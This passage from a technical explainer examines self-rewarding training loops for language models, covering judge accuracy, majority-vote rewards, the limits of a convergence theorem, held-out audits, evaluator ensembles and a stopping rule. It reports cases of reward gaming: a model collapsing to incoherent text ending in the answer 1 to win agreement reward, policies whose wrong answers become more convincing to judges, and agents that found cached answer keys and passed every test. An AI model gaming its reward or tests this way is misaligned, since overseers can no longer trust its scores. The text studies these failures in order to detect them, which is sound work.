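| Responses scored 5 that people ranked best (%) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average response length (apparently in characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
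| MT-Bench, other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

Self-training improved the judge's accuracy only slightly. Before training on the grading examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. The examples, which came from human rankings, added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The test covers about 190 prompts and, by a rough count, 500 pairs, so three points correspond to about 15 pairs. The test also uses responses written by people, whereas in the loop the judge must rank responses written by the policy.

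A perfect score from the judge was a weak sign of quality. The test prompts have 2.85 responses each on average, so a response picked at random is people's favourite about 35% of the time. Responses that the judge scored 5 were the favourite at most 44.3% of the time. This may help explain why a variant of the experiment that used imitation instead of DPO failed. The researchers added 11,254 responses with a score of 5 to the fine-tuning data, and the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. They found no configuration in which positive examples alone helped.

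The gains in chat are harder to interpret because the responses more than doubled in length and these win rates aren't adjusted for length. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they too favoured the later versions over the baseline. Mathematics scores on MT-Bench rose little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the Open Assistant prompts, few of which call for reasoning. A judge that scores faulty solutions as highly as sound ones would produce the same pattern, but they didn't measure the judge's accuracy by subject.

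The experiment's design limits what it can show about self-judging. The researchers did not include a run with version 1 as the judge in both rounds, so it is unclear whether the improvement in judging helped improve the policy. They also decided when to stop training by having an outside model, Claude 2, compare the latest responses with the previous ones every 200 steps.

The human rankings were probably essential. When the researchers repeated the loop without the grading examples, the model often failed to format its scores correctly, and most of the scores it did give were 4. That left only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next, and the resulting models performed much worse.

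### Judging the judgements

The later DPO pairs in that loop consist only of responses, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds training for the judge. The model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares two of its own judgements of the same response and picks the one that applies the grading instructions better.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples and then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The policy wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged every response 11 times, for a total of 385,000 judgements per round. The researchers used the average scores to choose DPO pairs for the policy. For the judge, they took the response with the most varied scores for each prompt and had the meta-judge compare the judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders. A win counted for less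 if the winning judgement was in the position that the meta-judge tended to favour. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results to score each judgement, and paired the best and worst judgements for DPO.

They also changed how the loop chooses responses, to stop them growing longer. The method treats responses in the top part of a prompt's score range as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. It picks the longest response in the bottom part as the loser. A setting determines what fraction of the range each part covers. If the scores run from 3.0 to 5.0 and the setting is 0.4, the winner is the shortest response scoring at least 4.2, and the loser is the longest scoring 3.8 or less. The setting was 0 in the first round, which used a simple length limit instead, and 0.4 in the last.

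The table compares this method with the same loop without judge training. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. Agreement is measured against people's rankings of Open Assistant responses.

| Round | Win rate, no judge training (%) | Win rate, meta-judge (%) | Agreement with people, no judge training (%) | Agreement with people, meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
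| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

The policy improved in every round, and its responses stayed around 2,000 characters long. But the judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and was back at its starting level by the fourth. The researchers suggest that the policy's responses had become less like the human-written ones in the test. If so, the judge could get better at ranking the policy's responses without getting better at ranking those in the test.

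Their tests on the original model's responses offer limited support for this. They had each judge pick the best and worst of seven responses and asked GPT-4 whether it agreed. Agreement rose from 61.7% to 64.5% over four rounds with the meta-judge, but it also reached 64.4% without judge training. On pairs where GPT-4 had a clear preference, agreement ended at 57.4% with the meta-judge and 53.0% without. Training the judge with the meta-judge may still have helped the policy in earlier rounds, when the difference between the judges was larger.

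The meta-judge's biases grew quickly. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, after one round of tuning. Its measured bias towards one position rose from 44% to 68%, and from 48% to 88% when the two judgements gave the same score.

The meta-judge, the judge and the policy share their weights, so a bias in one role can spread to the others. In the second round, almost every pair of judgements with different scores trained the judge to score higher, regardless of the response. This probably happened because the first round made generous judgements more likely, and the model then also favoured them when it compared judgements. After two rounds, the average score the judge gave to a fixed set of responses from the original model had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

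Leniency alone does not harm the selection of the best and worst responses, which depends only on the order of the scores. But as scores rise toward the maximum of 5, the judge has less room to separate good responses from better ones. It partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75, although it was instructed to give whole numbers. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They name position bias as an obstacle to further improvement in the third round, and the rising scores as a reason the judge became less able to tell responses apart.

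The policy had a higher win rate when it judged its own responses to select the first round's training pairs (27.9%) than when a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model selected them (24.6%). The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured longer responses.

They also tested the length-control setting in the fourth round without judge training. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 shortened the average response from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The ordinary win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-adjusted rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. Longer responses therefore raise the ordinary win rate, so the doubling from 9.9% to 20.4% in Yuan and colleagues' table probably overstates how much their model improved.

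### Rewarding agreement

On problems with short final answers, a model can evaluate itself without writing any judgements. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to those with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. They used this reward for online reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the results apply by analogy to training in rounds on selected responses.

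At first the method worked almost as well as training with answer keys. On two of the three training sets, MATH and past problems from the AIME competition, the model reached similar accuracy on new problems. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with answer keys eventually achieved, and then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. All its responses agreed, so it earned the full reward. Longer training on MATH led to a similar collapse, and so did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

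A model that answers every problem correctly also earns the full reward, so majority voting can't distinguish it from a collapsed model. Still, the collapse doesn't happen in the ideal calculation, where the policy can adjust its responses to each problem separately. One round of selection makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, which leaves no disagreement for later rounds to select on. In the earlier example, the share of problems the model gets wrong would stay at a quarter.

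The collapse can happen only because the model uses the same weights for every problem. An update that makes its answers agree on one problem also changes its answers to others, and always answering 1 is a simple way to earn the reward for agreement on all of them. Training on new problems keeps pushing the model toward such a rule. When the researchers trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on a separate, consistent answer to nearly every problem, the reward levelled off, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon reached agreement on all of them and had nothing more to learn.

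### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the errors in such rewards. They compared the reward a response received (r) with the reward an exact check would have given (r*) and with the reward the policy's own responses alone would have produced (r̃).

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to each of two problems. On problem A, 14 are correct. On problem B, four are correct, ten share the same wrong answer, and the other two are wrong in different ways. The researchers' measures give the following results for majority voting:

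- *Reward noise* is the average of |r − r*|. Voting makes no mistakes on problem A. On problem B it rewards the ten wrong responses and gives nothing to the four correct ones, so 14 of the 32 rewards are wrong, or 44%.
- *Self-feedback bias* is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|. With voting it always equals 1, because nothing except the policy's responses affects the reward.
- *Symmetry bias* compares under-rewarding with over-rewarding. Here the ratio of the two is 4/10, or 0.4. If errors fell equally often on correct and wrong responses, the ratio would match that of correct to wrong responses, 18/14, or 1.29. The difference is −0.89, and a negative value means that the reward leans towards mistakes.

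Such errors get worse when the model is more confident in a wrong answer. If the two other responses to problem B had agreed with the majority, every reward on that problem would have been wrong. A softer alternative to voting sets each response's reward to the share of responses that give the same answer. This lowers the noise on problem B from 88% to 59% but adds about 12% on problem A, where voting made no mistakes.

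To separate the effects of these errors, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered the model's final accuracy, until training collapsed. At the same level of noise, over-rewarding harmed training more than under-rewarding. Tying the reward to the policy's own predictions strengthened learning when the majority answer was right but made mistakes worse when it was wrong.

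They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems with several kinds of reward, again with online reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six math tests. RLER is their own remedy, and Co-rewarding was the best of the earlier methods they tried.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Solved within 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |
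| The model's own judgement | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of responses with the same answer | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |

Training on its own judgements roughly halved the model's accuracy, whereas self-judging improved results in chat. A model built for mathematics may be an unusually poor judge, and online training optimises more strongly than two or three rounds of DPO. The measures also differ, because in chat another language model usually decides which response is better, and it may favour the same kinds of responses as the model being trained.

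The softer reward did worse than majority voting, even though it makes smaller errors in the two-problem example. After training with any of the methods that lack an answer key, the model also solved fewer problems within eight attempts than it had before. Where average accuracy rose, the model had become more consistent at giving answers it could already find, but had lost some of the rarer ones.

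### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why such loops succeed. In their analysis, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Each round, a variant of DPO tunes the policy on this reward, with the latest policy as the reference. DPO's usual reweighting by exp(r/β) then gives

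$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and another wrong answer 10%. After three rounds, it gives the first wrong answer 86% of the time and the right one 14%. Each round makes the model's most common answer more common, whether that answer is right or wrong.

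Fu and colleagues study how reliably this sharpening works with limited data. They describe the starting policy by the average of one over the probability of its most likely response,

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where y₀*(x) is that response. If the top response has a probability of 10% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, κ₀ is 6. For a policy that spreads its probability almost evenly over a million responses, κ₀ is about a million. They prove that in hard cases a single round fails on a substantial share of prompts unless the number of samples is much larger than κ₀. Failing means that the model still gives its most likely response a probability of no more than one half.

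Their main theorem covers T rounds with n samples each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds of training overcome the weaknesses of the starting model.

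The definitions make this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Because c is a minimum over all prompts and all rounds, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so for a given c, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. c can also be extremely small for long responses. If every token of a 100-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%. With 10,000 samples per round, γ at 1 and δ at 0.5, and ignoring the hidden factors, the bound is almost 400%, so it rules nothing out.

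More fundamentally, the theorem is about confidence, not quality. Fu and colleagues call the policy's most likely response "optimal", but the proof doesn't require it to be correct. A model that answers 1 to every problem with complete confidence satisfies the guarantee.

The reward in the theorem matches some methods. Tan and colleagues' comparison included Intuitor, which rewards the model's own confidence and reached 33.7% accuracy, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. It doesn't match the loops in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the model writes a judgement and gives a score out of 5. The two kinds of reward can favour responses of different lengths. Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 100-token response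 scores −10.5 and a 200-token response scores −21.1. A loop with that reward should therefore favour short responses, but Yuan and colleagues' model wrote longer ones in every round.

Fu and colleagues also cite those experiments as evidence for their prediction that gains are large at first and then level off. In Yuan and colleagues' results, however, the win rate rose by 5.4 points in one round and 5.1 in the next. Three versions of one model are too few to confirm or refute an exponential decay.

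### Separating the judge from the policy

Most remedies weaken the connection between what the policy currently favours and what earns a reward. The simplest is to stop updating the labels. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority-vote answers to the training problems as a fixed answer key. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with constantly updated votes. The fixed key keeps its original mistakes, but later changes in the policy can't add new ones. At least for majority voting, this is evidence against the idea that fresh labels from an improved model drive the gains.

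Another option is to stop training before the collapse. On DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so answer keys for 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training on easier problems is an alternative that needs no answer keys. The researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's responses agreed most, and trained on it for three full passes without a collapse. Accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with answer keys. The reward rose to around 0.9 almost immediately, which may have left little reward to gain from a shortcut, but the researchers say a collapse could still occur with longer training.

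Tan and colleagues' RLER uses a second version of the model as a partial check on the first. Each version writes eight responses to a problem, and the method averages each answer's share across the two versions before choosing the most common answer. Suppose one version gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60%, while the other gives the right answer 45% of the time and a different wrong answer 55%. Either version alone would produce a wrong majority answer, but on average the right answer has 42.5%, ahead of 30% and 27.5% for the wrong ones. If both versions made the same mistake, the wrong answer would win with 57.5%. The researchers trained each version on a different part of the problems to keep their mistakes different.

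RLER also adjusts the reward to the level of agreement. When the two versions are confident, the reward is close to a plain majority vote, and when they aren't, less common answers still get partial credit. A selection step then uses fewer responses with the majority answer when confidence in it is low. On problems where the majority was wrong, this lowered the average reward error from 65.5% to 50.5%. After training, the researchers merged the weights of both versions into one model. Removing the second version reduced accuracy more than removing any other part.

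RLER finished 2.2 percentage points above Co-rewarding and 1.4 below training with answer keys. The gap to answer keys was much larger on AIME 2024, where RLER scored 23.3% and training with answer keys scored 32.1%, although that test has only 30 problems. Merging requires both versions of the model to have the same architecture. If they also start from the same weights, they are likely to share many of the original model's misconceptions, which voting between them can't correct.

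Developers can also compare judgements across rounds instead of across models. Fu and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues (2025) that adds a regularisation term to make DPO's implied rewards more consistent from one round to the next. A simpler version would be to keep only the pairs that the judges from two successive rounds rank in the same order. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, 94% of the remaining pairs are correct. But this check misses any mistake that both judges make, such as preferring a worse response because it is longer. If the later judge has inherited all of the earlier one's mistakes, the two always agree, so no pairs are removed and accuracy stays at 80%.

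## Checking the loop against an independent measure

A rising score can mean that the policy's responses have improved, or that its mistakes have become harder for the evaluator to catch. In the twenty-round example, the judge's pass rate rose in every round, but accuracy peaked after the third. Developers can tell these cases apart only by measuring quality independently of the evaluator.

### Held-out audits

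A held-out audit is a measure of true quality that the evaluator never sees and that no training or selection step uses. For school mathematics, it can be a few hundred problems with known answers, none of them in the training set. After each round, the policy attempts the problems, a program compares its final answers with the key, and only the developers see the result. The policy must not have access to the key. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes agents that found cached answer keys in their working environment and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%.

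The right audit depends on the evaluator. Comparing responses with an answer key can reveal that a judge accepts wrong answers. Someone would have to read the working to catch an exact check accepting the lucky addition in the pencils problem, because the final answer there is correct.

A second judge or reward model needs no answer key, but it helps only where its mistakes differ from the evaluator's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five small language models differing only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data. The 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of n responses, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its picks higher than reward models from other runs did. A second reward model that shares the evaluator's pretraining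 therefore tends to be too lenient a check. The researchers also graded their tuned policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a prompted model that had never seen those data. The prompted model's grades showed more cases where quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

Judges from different companies can share mistakes too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

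An audit also loses its independence when developers use it to choose between policies. Suppose they save ten checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and keep the one that scores highest on 500 audit questions. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the winner would score about 3.4 points above its true accuracy by luck alone. (The checkpoints answer the same questions, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.)

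In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how much reusing a held-out set can inflate scores on it. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. They then chose attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and the held-out set. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set. Their remedy is to give the analyst access to the held-out data only through a program. If the training and held-out results are close, the program reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with added noise. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that this method quickly becomes unusable when many of the ideas tested turn out to be bad.

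Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the uses that can spoil a held-out set. A short loop can limit this damage by using very little information from the audit. If the audit's only output is "continue" or "stop", a four-round loop has five possible histories, so the chance of a badly misleading audit is at most five times the chance for a policy fixed in advance. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, a fixed policy's score has about a 1.1% chance of being more than four points off. For the policy chosen by the stopping rule, the chance is below 6%. Reading the failed audit questions and writing training prompts to fix those failures would use far more information from the audit. Developers who want an unbiased final figure need another set of questions that they use only once.

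### An audit of a self-judging loop

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a held-out answer key to audit a model that judges its own answers. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. The same model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without a key, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Each DPO pair consisted of an answer that passed and one that failed. Most runs had two rounds.

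Qwen3-4B can normally solve most of these problems. Zhou lowered its accuracy by turning off its reasoning mode and making it reply in a fixed format, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to accept. On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average over three runs. True accuracy changed little, from 0.209 to 0.202.

The difference between the two figures is the judge-truth gap. Let a be the policy's accuracy and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes a(1 − FNR) correct answers and (1 − a)FPR wrong ones. Subtracting a from the total gives

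$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} - a\cdot\text{FNR}.$$

Before training, 79.1% of the answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65.1% of those and rejected about 3.6% of the correct ones, so its acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. After training, this gap was 0.74. Most of the final gap was therefore present before training because the judge was already poor, and training on its verdicts added the remaining 0.23.

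Since FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is about 0.8 here. When a is the policy's current accuracy, this bound follows from the definitions, because no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment shows how close to the bound training can push the gap. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there, while accuracy remained flat. The judge's mistakes grew quickly and then levelled off, because it was already accepting almost everything.

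A small gap doesn't show that a judge is accurate. If a policy is right half the time and the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the gap is zero. The gap can also be small because the policy is rarely wrong, even if the judge accepts many of the wrong answers it sees. When Zhou let the policies reason at length, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. In one of these runs, the policy was 84% accurate before training, and after training the judge accepted 54% of its wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the gap was slightly negative. An audit should therefore record how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, as well as the gap.

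A control experiment links the inflation to the judge's verdicts. Zhou kept the data and the DPO procedure the same but rewarded responses that matched the answer key. The gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 3 points. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat.

Zhou also had other models judge the policy's answers before and after training. The table shows the run with the smallest effect of the three.

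| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |

Wrong answers passed every judge more often after training, although training had used only one of the judges. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the change. The effect was much smaller on the Llama judge than on the Qwen judges, which suggests that some of what the policy learned was specific to its own model family.

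The result also varies between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

Selection can widen the gap even without tuning. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. Choosing the program it preferred raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, while the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59. A loop that tuned on these programs would start with data hardly better than the policy's ordinary output.

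### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first tried to improve the judge by telling it to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when uncertain. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer first, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the sample. The judge could see the policy's answer in both conditions, but hiding it until the judge had solved the problem gave a similar false-positive rate on all 1,319 test problems, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

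This can work because a judge that answers independently of the policy accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. The judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The earlier rate of 71.9% is far above this, so the judge must have been relying on the policy's answer despite the instruction to solve the problem.

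The method may work less well outside this artificial setting. The judge and the policy started as the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy only 20% because Zhou had stopped the policy from reasoning. Matching the judge's answer was therefore almost as good as matching an answer key. In an ordinary loop the policy reasons too, and the two would tend to fail on the same problems. If the judge could solve only 40% of the problems that the policy got wrong, the limit would rise from 7% to 60%. Extra reasoning may also explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the model that solved the problems independently could reason for up to 2,048.

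In the programming test, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, most of whose solutions were wrong.

Zhou also repeated the training loop with the hidden-answer method as the reward. Over three runs, the method stopped the inflation and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. If developers reuse the method's answers in later rounds, the judge's original mistakes persist, as they do with the fixed key that Shafayat and colleagues built from majority votes.

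Zhou is the paper's only author, and the training experiments use only 128 problems per round. The method also needs answers that a program can match. Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work, which might extend the method by having the judge commit to grading criteria first.

### Ensembles of evaluators

Developers can also combine several evaluators, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

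Besides averaging the scores and taking the lowest, they tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$r(x,y) = \text{mean of the } r_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\cdot\text{variance of the } r_i(x,y).$$

Suppose five reward models all give one response 2.5, and give another 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0. The second response has the higher average, 2.8 to 2.5, because of a single outlier. The first has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 1.9. With the disagreement penalty at λ = 0.5, the first also scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5.

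With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. The researchers tested n up to 12,500, equivalent to almost seven ideal rounds of best of 4. They saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised disagreement among its members, but averaging the scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, all three methods still led to some overoptimisation unless the researchers added a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

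Random label errors probably favour ensembles, because models trained with different seeds can fit them differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and got more modest results. In best-of-n summarisation, single reward models achieved an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. An ensemble of five that shared a pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining runs reached 90%. Under reinforcement learning, even the more varied ensemble did not prevent some faults. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All five reward models scored these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that need fewer computing resources, for instance by giving one shared model several scoring layers. However, sharing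 more of the model also makes the scorers less likely to make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average verdict is as reliable as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable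 readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

Better judges can still make many of the same mistakes. The errors of the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Combining six frontier judges with five small open ones raised the equivalent to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But adding judges with more independent errors helps only if they are also accurate enough. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three frontier judges alone.

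In Zhou's experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all three agreed still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers in the run shown above. Most of this comes from the judges' individual weakness, since all three would have accepted 47% even if their errors had been independent. When Zhou trained policies on the panel's verdicts, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

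A strict panel can also make a shared error compound faster. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct responses, and all three always accept one kind of convincing error. With a single judge and fresh verdicts each round, the ratio of convincing errors to correct responses grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11, per round. If the judges reject correct responses independently, the panel accepts only 73% of them, and the factor rises to 1.37. After five rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.7 with one judge and 4.9 with the panel. The panel removes other errors more quickly, so early results would look good.

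### A stopping rule

Wahi ran loops in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and treated it as a warning sign if the training score had risen since the last round but the held-out score hadn't. The same comparison works for select-and-tune training, but it needs an allowance for chance, because the audit score will fail to rise about half the time when nothing has really changed.

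Developers can set up the rule by first testing the starting policy twice on the same audit questions, before training begins. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from one model. Any difference between the two results comes from random sampling and shows how much audit results vary when the policy hasn't changed. After each round, developers measure the evaluator's average score on new prompts and the policy's accuracy on the audit.

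| Evaluator's score | Audit accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Clearly rises | Continue |
| Rises | No clear change | Pause and enlarge the audit before another round |
| Rises | Clearly falls | Stop and return to the best earlier policy |
| Doesn't rise | No clear rise | Stop, because selection is no longer helping |

The audit should compare each policy with the best earlier policy as well as the previous one. In the twenty-round example, accuracy never falls by a full point in a single round, but by round 12 it is more than five points below its peak.

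To decide whether a fall is clear, developers can compare the two policies question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only the earlier policy answered correctly and c the number that only the new one did. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass/fail results, uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If 46 questions go from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right, z is 2.8. Chance alone would produce a z more than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time, so this counts as a clear fall in accuracy.

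Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the 5% level,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where v is the variance of the change in score from question to question. For pass/fail answers, v is the share of questions whose result changes, minus δ². To detect a five-point fall when 10% of questions go from right to wrong and 5% go the other way, v is 0.1475 and the audit needs 464 questions.

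| Audit design for detecting a five-point fall | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions, 15% of results change | 464 |
| Same questions, 25% of results change | 778 |
| New questions for each policy, accuracy near 50% | 1,562 |

Testing both policies on the same questions helps because the mix of easy and hard questions is the same for each. With Zhou's sample of 128 questions and 15% of results changing, a single run could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 9.5 points. With the full test set of 1,319 questions, it could detect a fall of about three points.

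Developers with few questions can have each policy answer every question several times and average the results. With Miller's illustrative variances, detecting a five-point change takes 1,396 questions with one answer each, or 454 with ten answers each. More answers can't make up for too few questions, because they don't reduce the variation between questions.

Checking after every round raises the risk of a false alarm. Over four rounds, a 5% risk per check can add up to almost 20%. Lowering the risk per check to 1.25% keeps the total below 5%, but raises the number of questions needed from 464 to 658.

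These numbers assume that the questions are unrelated. If several questions concern the same passage, a policy that misreads the passage may fail them all. Miller found that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a score. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, an audit needs four times as many questions. Adding judges doesn't solve this. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations, the difference between good and bad responses looked significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

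### Audits for open-ended writing

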